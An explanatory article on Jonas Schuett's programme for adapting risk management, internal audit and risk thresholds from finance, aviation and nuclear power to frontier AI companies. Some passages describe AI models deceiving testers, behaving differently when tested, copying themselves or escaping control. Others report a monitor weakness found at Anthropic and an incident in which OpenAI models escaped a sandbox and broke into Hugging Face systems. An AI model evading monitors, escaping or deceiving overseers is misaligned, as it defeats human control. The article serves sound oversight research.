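# Jonas Schuett's programme for bringing risk management from safety-critical industries to frontier AI companies

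## Who Jonas Schuett is and what he proposes

Jonas Schuett is a legal scholar who studies how companies that build the most capable AI models should manage the risks those models pose to society. He leads the Risk Management Team at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. He mainly proposes that AI companies adapt practices that banks, nuclear operators and the aviation industry already use to limit risk. He now publishes as Jonas Freund.

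Schuett has a law degree from Heidelberg and a doctorate in law from Goethe University Frankfurt. GovAI set up his team in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). According to his staff page, GovAI's *Jonas Freund*, he sits on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability and the board of the Institute for Law & AI, and regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments. He is therefore close to the companies he writes about. Before GovAI, he advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI and interned at Google DeepMind, according to his older profile, OECD's *Jonas Schuett*. He also worked as a consultant at the accounting firm KPMG. Posting on a forum as jonasschuett, he wrote that he was particularly interested in what AI companies could learn from banks.

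### Risk management and its terms

Schuett uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. This definition is relative, so models drop out of the category when newer ones overtake them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but none of them still qualifies. Rules written for "frontier" developers therefore cover a set of models that changes over time.

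Risk management is the work of identifying, estimating, judging and reducing risks, and monitoring the result. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) set out the usual sequence, drawing largely on ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in organisations. A company might apply this sequence to the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

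1. In planning, the company settles which models and harms are in scope and how much risk it will accept.
2. In identification, it works out the routes to harm, such as a user with little training who asks the model for laboratory advice.
3. In analysis, it estimates how likely each route is and how bad the outcome would be.
4. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with the limit it set during planning.
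5. In mitigation, it reduces the risk, for example by filtering dangerous requests, until what remains is acceptable.

Monitoring and review run alongside all of this, since a trick that gets past the filter can make last month's estimate worthless.

"Risk" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference matters for methods that come from finance. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities as well as losses. Safety engineers mean the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues use the engineers' meaning and count only harm to individuals, groups and society, not the company's own legal, financial and reputational losses. A method that a firm built to protect itself must therefore be repurposed before it can protect outsiders.

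Three more terms recur throughout Schuett's work. Risk governance is how an organisation assigns responsibility for risk and oversees the people who hold it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must take set precautions. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

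### The case for borrowing

Schuett states his central argument most plainly in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argues that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should apply good practice that already exists elsewhere "instead of reinventing the wheel". He says they must still invent new methods for some problems, and names alignment techniques (ways of making a model reliably do what its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety frameworks. He concedes that applying existing practice might not be enough, but says companies "should not skip this obvious first step".

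Koessler and Schuett (2023) make a similar concession in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* about the techniques they collected from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They say that risk professionals will find the techniques obvious, and that the techniques "will not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI. Schuett therefore already grants most of the objection that AI risks are too new for old methods. To answer him, a critic has to show that the borrowed methods add nothing or that they do damage, for example by giving a board false comfort or by using up effort that new methods need.

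Some evidence suggests that established risk management fits frontier AI poorly. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. They also find that emerging frontier AI safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. Schuett can read this as a gap that companies should close, but it may equally mean that the established methods need heavy alteration first. His argument also uses "best practice" to mean what mature industries commonly do and their supervisors recommend, which is weaker evidence for a practice than a measured reduction in harm.

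Schuett borrows the three lines model and internal audit mainly from finance. The model divides risk work among those who run the business, those who support and challenge them, and internal audit, a team independent of senior management that reports to the board on whether risk management works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was an early attempt to fit the model to AI companies. He takes explicit criteria for how much risk is acceptable, as well as safety cases, from nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, including Schuett, 2024) adapted the method to AI.

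Schuett, whose surname is now Freund, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries. The paper calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish.

### Five problems for frontier developers

In the internal audit article Schuett lists five problems that make frontier AI hard to govern:

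- Unexpected capabilities: a model can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and its developer may fail to notice them during training or even after release.
- Deployment safety: developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, partly because users find ways around its safeguards.
- Proliferation: frontier models spread quickly, whether through online access, imitation by other developers, open release or theft.
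- Risk assessment: many of the possible harms have no precedent, so companies have little data from which to estimate how likely or how severe they are.
- Risk governance: judging by public information, frontier developers mostly do not follow established practice in assigning and overseeing responsibility for risk.

Schuett says that the list is incomplete and that its items overlap. Unexpected capabilities, unsafe deployment and proliferation arise from the technology and the market around it. A committee or audit team cannot eliminate them, and can at most find out whether the company is handling them badly. Poor risk governance, however, is a fault in the companies that they could correct without any scientific advance, so the case for borrowing from safety-critical industries is strongest there.

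### The 2023 expert survey

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and six GovAI colleagues surveyed specialists to find out which safety practices they already supported. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The survey asked about "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added Microsoft and Meta because their research was similar. The survey was based on a simple model of how practices become law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies adopt them, and legislators codify the standards. It was meant to help best practices emerge.

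The researchers selected participants deliberately rather than at random. They first chose sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society and others, including government), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and positions, and also considered who was available and willing. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55.4%) responded, a high rate for surveys of AI researchers.

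Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent took 11 minutes. The mean score across all statements was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and a majority agreed with all but one of the statements. The table lists the top five, the bottom five, and four risk governance practices from other industries.

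| Practice | Mean score | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | 1 |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | 2 |
| Third-party audits of models | 1.8 | 3 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.8 | 4 |
| Red teaming (outsiders probe a model for faults) | 1.8 | 5 |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 | 26 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.4 | 27 |
| Internal audit | 1.3 | 36 |
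| Enterprise risk management framework | 1.0 | 44 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.9 | 46 |
| Notifying people whom a model will harm | 0.9 | 47 |
| Letting rival labs scrutinise models | 0.7 | 48 |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.6 | 49 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.4 | 50 |

Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of the top five items. The most contested item, which 16.2% opposed, was the proposal that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones.

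The middle rows are the most relevant to Schuett's programme. The experts favoured risk assessments and tests of models, while the company structures he wants to import all scored in the lower half, though still positively. On enterprise risk management, an organisation-wide approach to risk, 25.5% answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents had never come across the idea, and regretted not explaining it better. When they asked which practices were missing from the list, one person suggested the three lines model. In 2023, then, many of the field's leading specialists knew little about the tools of ordinary corporate risk management. That supports Schuett's complaint about neglect, but it also means that the survey provides only weak backing for those tools.

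Respondents from AGI labs were the most favourable group, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The gaps between the labs and each of the other two groups were statistically significant, but should be read with some caution. The groups were small (25 people from labs and 13 from each of the others), and the test compared individual ratings, so one person could count up to fifty times. No single practice showed a significant difference, though the direction of a few gaps is suggestive. Lab respondents gave 0.5 to notifying a state actor before deployment, while academics gave 1.5, and lab respondents were less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities.

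### Why agreement is not evidence of effect

The 51 experts could all be right about what labs should do, but their agreement does not establish it, partly because of how they were selected. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew, that those who responded may differ from those who did not, and that they looked mainly for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They recommend that later surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. The survey largely lacked these specialists, an awkward omission for a programme built on lessons from their industries, since they are best placed to say how well the practices work there.

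The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers examine the paper. Both were broadly positive. The first, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), warned that safety-minded respondents were probably over-represented and that abstract agreement is hard to put into practice. The statements mentioned no downsides, and in the summary *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, one reviewer asks whether respondents would still back red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The reviewers also noticed a circularity, since the researchers drew some statements from what labs already did or planned to do and then put them to a group that included many lab employees. They also doubted that the answers could support the paper's conclusion that labs need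 to improve their risk governance. That conclusion depends on what labs actually do, which the respondents did not report.

Even with a better sample and sharper questions, the survey would measure expert opinion rather than whether the measures work, and experts can agree unanimously about a practice that nobody has tried at an AI company. To learn whether internal audit works there, someone would have to observe AI companies that have it and record how many faulty risk assessments the auditors catch, whether managers correct them, and whether comparable companies without auditors miss more. The survey does show that, as of 2023, few specialists objected in principle to most of these measures, a more limited finding that is still useful to a regulator.

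A later survey addressed some of the objections. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including critical infrastructure, democratic processes, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Only 7.9% worked in industry. The researchers asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, and why, which is closer to the right question than whether labs "should" adopt it. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed that outside audits of models before deployment would be effective. For governance structures such as board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, 59% to 79% agreed, which is more support than the 2023 ranking would suggest. These are still judgements about expected effects, and Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence.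 Their questions also assumed that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators oversaw it.

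## Who manages risk in an AI company and who checks

The people who know an AI model best are usually also the people who want to release it. Internal audit and the other company structures that ranked low in the 2023 expert survey address this common conflict of interest. The three lines model is meant to manage it, and Schuett has worked out who would make up each line in an AI company.

The first line is the people who build models and products, who are responsible for the risks. A research lead or product manager is responsible for a single system, and the managers above them for broader areas. Schuett would usually give final responsibility to one executive, such as the chief technology officer, because sharing it tends to weaken it. The second line supports and challenges the first. It includes the risk management team, led by a chief risk officer, and the legal team if its lawyers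 advise rather than make decisions. Schuett thinks companies should probably not add their safety, ethics and policy teams to the second line, because those teams rarely see risk management as their job. Internal audit, the third line, usually reports to the board through its audit committee.

### From a test result to the board

A company's safety framework might require stronger safeguards before the release of any model that reaches a capability threshold for help with biological weapons. If the threshold were completing 60 out of 100 laboratory-planning tasks, a new model that completed 58 would fall just short.

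The research lead gets the result three weeks before the planned launch. She truthfully reports that the model is below the threshold. But the warning could be lost without anyone lying, because she leaves out that the testers had only two days to draw out the model's abilities and that a score from 100 tasks has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way.

A good risk team asks for the full test record, notices how short the testing was, and recommends that the company act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The chief risk officer takes that recommendation to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This could still fail if the risk team sees only a summary, if nobody on it can judge a biology test, or if the chief risk officer gives way to pressure to launch.

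Internal auditors check whether the company's testing is reliable in general. They compare records with summaries and interview testers, and they might tell the audit committee that two-day tests regularly understate what models can do. If they only review the testing team six months after this launch, that finding comes too late to affect it. If everything works, the chief risk officer tells the directors that the model is close to the threshold, the head of audit tells them that the score is probably too low, and they can delay the release. Without the auditors, part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them.

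### The record in other industries

The model is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had adopted it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. The 2015 figure excludes respondents who did not know the model, so it probably overstates adoption. Both surveys questioned auditors, to whom the model gives a prominent role, and neither measured whether it reduced risk.

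Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the result measures only perception. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, which mainly protect the company itself. Schuett suggests that good evidence is scarce partly because nobody can run randomised trials on company structures, and partly because firms apply the model so differently that they are hard to compare (a point he credits to OpenAI's GPT-3). He also accepts that findings from other industries might not apply to AI companies, which concentrate on research and whose technology creates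 a wider range of risks.

The main criticisms of the model come from banking. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), whom Schuett summarises, argued that banks rewarded first-line staff for profit more than for caution. They also argued that second-line teams were not independent enough of the first line and often lacked the skill to challenge it, and that some auditors knew too little. Other critics say that several layers of control create a false sense of security, because everyone can assume someone else will catch the problem. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but says they "do not put into question the model as a whole". He adds that practitioners have improved the model, and that rival versions with four or five lines are more complicated and much less popular.

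These replies are only partly convincing. Schuett notes that habit could explain the model's popularity. Redrawing the lines also does not solve the incentive problem, because a company still decides what it pays and promotes people for, and a delayed release can be very expensive for an AI developer. His reply about skills is stronger, since a company can hire and train better staff, though he admits that few people know both AI and auditing.

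The 2008 financial crisis is hard to interpret as evidence about the "three lines of defense" model. Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the crisis, so critics can say the model failed its most important test. However, its name probably first appeared in print only in 2003, and many risk professionals first heard of the model after the crisis, when supervisors began to recommend it. Schuett treats its failure to prevent past scandals and crises as weak evidence against it, and suggests that firms may have implemented it badly. That may be right, but no failure can count against the model if every failure is blamed on bad implementation. A fairer test would define good implementation in advance, for example as having risk staff whose pay does not depend on launches and a head of audit whom only the board can dismiss.

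### What internal audit could add

Schuett argues that internal auditors could help a frontier developer find practices that look sound but do not work. A company's capability tests might mislead because nobody tested for a certain ability, because laboratory results do not predict behaviour in the real world, or because the testers also built the model. A future model might behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Frameworks can require a pause when safeguards fall short, and because a pause would be extremely costly, the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

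Auditors would also inform the board. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI, whose directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed anything. They might have given the directors better evidence, but a board also needs enough power to withstand its own staff and investors.

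Finally, internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire them if they speak up. Auditors who do not answer to management could take the concern to the board while keeping dangerous details inside the company. This is not a typical task for internal audit, and it depends on employees believing that the auditors are independent.

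Schuett concedes that internal audit slows releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months. He replies that delay can also benefit the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument does not apply when a release would be profitable for the company but dangerous for everyone else. Schuett also concedes that senior managers can use informal influence to control an audit team, which is why he wants outside checks as well, and that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors are able and willing to find faults.

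Schuett left open how a company would set up such a team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up that question and identify four choices:

- **Scope.** Auditors can examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance. Findings about models are the most direct but go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer, but can lose touch with technical reality. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.
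- **Staffing.** A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists, since the most secret material can then stay with employees.
- **Frequency.** High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.
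- **Access.** Auditors might see only policies and organisation charts, or also internal reports, staff and technical systems. More access makes their conclusions stronger and leaks more damaging.

This is an analysis of options, and no frontier developer has tested the recommended combination. The figures on frequency also show a weakness in the original proposal. In the example above, even a six-week review would finish three weeks after the launch unless the board delayed the release until the auditors reported.

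An ethics board is another possible check. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. These choices interact. A board with binding powers but no staff would have to rely on the company's account of its own models, while a well-resourced board that only advises could identify a danger but be unable to stop the release. Schuett thinks an ethics board could share the third line's work with internal audit, provided it is independent of management.

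### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers are harder for a company's executives to influence, but they know less about the company. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), including Schuett, propose that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues see advantages in pairing one of the Big Four accounting firms, which understand compliance work but know little about frontier AI, with an evaluation organisation such as METR, which has the opposite strengths.

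The versions they describe give reviewers very different levels of access. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm looks at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company delays nothing if it fails the review. These reviewers would not see the research lead's test record in the example above, so they could not notice what she left out. The "more ambitious" version adds internal reports and staff interviews, and the "comprehensive" version adds technical systems such as codebases and monitoring tools.

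Even a comprehensive review establishes only that the company followed its own framework, so a company can pass with weak or vague commitments. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as speculative. Reviewers may also be lenient because they want to keep a large client, and employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation. Proposed remedies include anonymous reporting channels and reviewers who sell the company no other services.

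*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Schuett co-wrote as Jonas Freund, proposes that auditors check more than compliance and also judge a company's safety and security practices against regulations and industry standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels so that outsiders can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
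|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks with one system, plus selected documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled probing; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months with several systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff from across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
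| 3 (high) | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous verification of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampering in the chip supply chain | Several million dollars a year |

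The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the example, level 1 auditors might run their own biology tests, but they would take most of the company's statements on trust. Level 2 auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read its release decisions, which would give them a reasonable chance of finding the two-day test behind the score of 58. In January 2026 the paper described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible, but expressed hope that heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. The cost figures are loose estimates. Several co-authors work for evaluation organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market its recommendations are meant to create.

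### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose bringing evaluators into the company's offices. Schuett is again a co-author, under the name Freund. The evaluators would get about as much access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar risk work. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, for example to write code or run experiments, because an outsider who can only send queries to a model cannot see what permissions it has inside the company or who monitors it.

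Two trials have taken place. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity and so made it much less likely to monitor them. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for the value of working on site.

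In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating an incident from internal testing. OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Embedded evaluators can therefore find out whether particular safeguards work in live conditions, but they can learn little about a company as a whole from trials this short and narrow.

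Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for taking unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and the company could remove only sensitive information. But the paper also suggests that contracts could let a company withdraw before publication. A company could use such a clause to withhold the findings that outsiders most need, so a report from an evaluator who had accepted one would deserve less trust.

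### What the companies have now

In the 2024 version of his internal audit article, Schuett judged from public information that frontier developers had no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit team. That finding is two years old and should not be taken as current. It also covered only the developers, not their parent companies. In 2022 he noted that big technology companies, including Google DeepMind's owner Alphabet, seemed to have internal auditors, though those teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

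Since then the companies have opened up more to outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues name two bodies that could hear the evaluators' most serious concerns, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Homewood and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council could likewise receive compliance reports. Such bodies can act on a warning, but they still need someone to find the problem and report it.

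Anthropic has described its structure in the most detail because it went public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

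These voting rights affect how independent any auditor could be. Dario Amodei sits on the board and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it, so internal auditors would report to a board that includes two of the executives whose work they examine. The usual safeguard is an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors. At Anthropic, the trust could strengthen this safeguard by choosing directors who understand AI testing well enough to question a score of 58.

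## How to estimate AI risk and decide how much is acceptable

In the biology test example, a score of 58 fell short only because the company had set its capability threshold at 60. It could have chosen 50 or 70. To justify any of these numbers, the company would have to estimate how much harm a model with that ability might lead to and decide how much harm it will tolerate. Schuett looks to industries with long experience of both tasks.

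### Ten techniques from other industries

For their 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010, a leading standard on risk assessment techniques, and added methods popular in the industries they were studying. They selected ten methods that can handle harm to society and rare, extreme events, and dropped those designed to keep workers reliable on routine tasks or to predict hardware failures.

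| Stage | Technique | What a company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Imagines possible futures and looks for risks in them | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Works back from a harm by repeatedly asking why it might occur | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories, which helps reveal gaps | Strongly recommended |
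| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event would change the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Maps the controls before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
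| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which control of a system could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Asks staff set questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |

The Delphi technique and risk matrices both normally depend on estimates of likelihood. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers, usually over two to four rounds. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in American mental health care would happen over 30 years. This is weak evidence that the technique can forecast unprecedented disasters, and they warn companies not to take the results at face value. *Why do Experts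 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes "dramatically different views" among prominent AI researchers and reports that many skilled specialists have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Further Delphi rounds could bring such a group closer to agreement without making its estimates correct.

When likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies instead rate vulnerability as high, medium or low, depending mainly on whether effective controls exist. This is more practical than estimating likelihood because a company can inspect its own controls. But a company cannot tell from a "medium" rating whether a risk is below a numerical limit.

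### Bow tie analysis

A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is a model that copies itself during or just after training. The analysts first list possible causes. The model might have access to extra hardware, or it might persuade an employee to provide it. They then add preventive controls between each cause and the event, such as isolating the training computers from other networks or requiring several people to approve access.

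They then list the consequences, such as copies that survive a shutdown, or staff who cannot tell whether they have found every copy. Between the event and these consequences, they add reactive controls, such as software that detects copies and a response plan. More thorough versions also record what could make each control fail. For example, a rule that two people must approve access provides only one check if one of them approves every request unread.

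The method works if the analysts already know the main causes and the controls fail independently. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that it does not account for interactions and often records existing knowledge rather than producing any. For example, a model that could persuade an employee to grant access might also persuade them to ignore the alarm, and the diagram would then show a single control as two.

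### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems, in which an accident can happen even though no single part has broken. Koessler and Schuett describe how a company could apply it before training a new model:

1. The analysts decide what belongs to the system, including only parts over which the company has some control. Here that means the model, the computers and software that train it, and the staff. They list the losses to prevent (the model escapes human control), the hazards that could lead there (it gains internet access) and the constraints that should prevent those hazards.
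2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what can act on each part and what feedback they receive. Engineers can shut down the training run, and tests during training tell them how the model is behaving.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A controller might fail to act, act when it is dangerous to do so, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or too short a time. The engineers might let training continue when they should stop it.
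4. They ask why that could happen. The tests might have missed a dangerous ability, or the model might have deceived the people running them.

This can get detailed. In one aviation example, an unsafe action is the flight crew's failure to brake by hand when the automatic brakes are not slowing the plane enough. A possible cause is that the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, which misleads both the crew and the automatic system.

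STPA needs a clear boundary, an accurate picture of who controls what, and feedback that reflects the real state of the system. It has a large advantage for AI because it does not need accident statistics. However, a company controls very little of what happens after it releases a model for anyone to download, so an analysis limited to what the company controls would miss most of the danger. STPA's inventors say it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, but critics think it may only find different ones. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow ties and save STPA for complex problems.

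### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

A risk threshold is a limit on risk, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a cap, in percentage points, on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is easier to check because a company can test what its model can do, but it doesn't include the reason that level of ability is too dangerous. A risk threshold is defined by the harm people want to avoid, but to apply it, a company must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

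Koessler and colleagues concede that such estimates are currently "highly unreliable". They therefore want companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already does this for catastrophic aircraft accidents.

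As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack. It believes that 20 groups a year attempt one, and that without AI each has a 1 in a million chance of success. The yearly chance without AI is then about 1 in 50,000. The company's limit is five times higher, so it reaches the limit when its model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed. It could then run a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only the internet, and set its capability threshold at the result that it thinks corresponds to a fivefold increase in the chance of success.

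| Attempts per year | Yearly chance without AI | Increase the ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Tenfold |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | Fivefold |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | Already over the ceiling |

The number of attempts is hard to estimate because the people making them try to stay hidden. If there are 200 a year, the risk is twice the ceiling before anyone uses AI, and no capability threshold can reduce it. The model might also lead more people to try. If attempts rose from 20 to 40, the risk would stay within the ceiling only if the model made each attempt at most two and a half times as likely to succeed.

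A safety margin helps with modest errors. For example, a company that thought there might be 60 attempts instead of 20 could limit the increase to about 1.7 times. But no reasonable margin covers an input that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins, though Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' capability thresholds often lack them.

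The calculation is still useful because it shows that the company should find out more about attempted attacks before spending another month refining the biology test. It also shows that a threshold of 60 out of 100 already depends on assumptions about attackers, even if nobody has written them down.

### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett has since asked other experts about the idea. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 to 2, the same scale as in the 2023 survey, though many skipped some statements. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

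| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Existing thresholds from other industries should help justify those for AI | 0.61 |
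| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants liked risk thresholds in principle but only mildly supported Schuett's proposal for using them. Their worry that other industries' limits might not apply to AI outweighed their interest in borrowing them. They favoured two limits. Risk above the upper limit would be unacceptable, and risk below the lower one would need no further reduction. Between the two, companies would keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle that safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable".

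Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, so the survey may have implied that they were. The results are better evidence of which kind of threshold experts prefer than of whether any kind would work.

Companies have mostly avoided stating such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the use of terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more specific and defined catastrophic misuse in its framework by expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. The usefulness of such a threshold depends on how accurately the company can estimate the risk.

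### Safety cases

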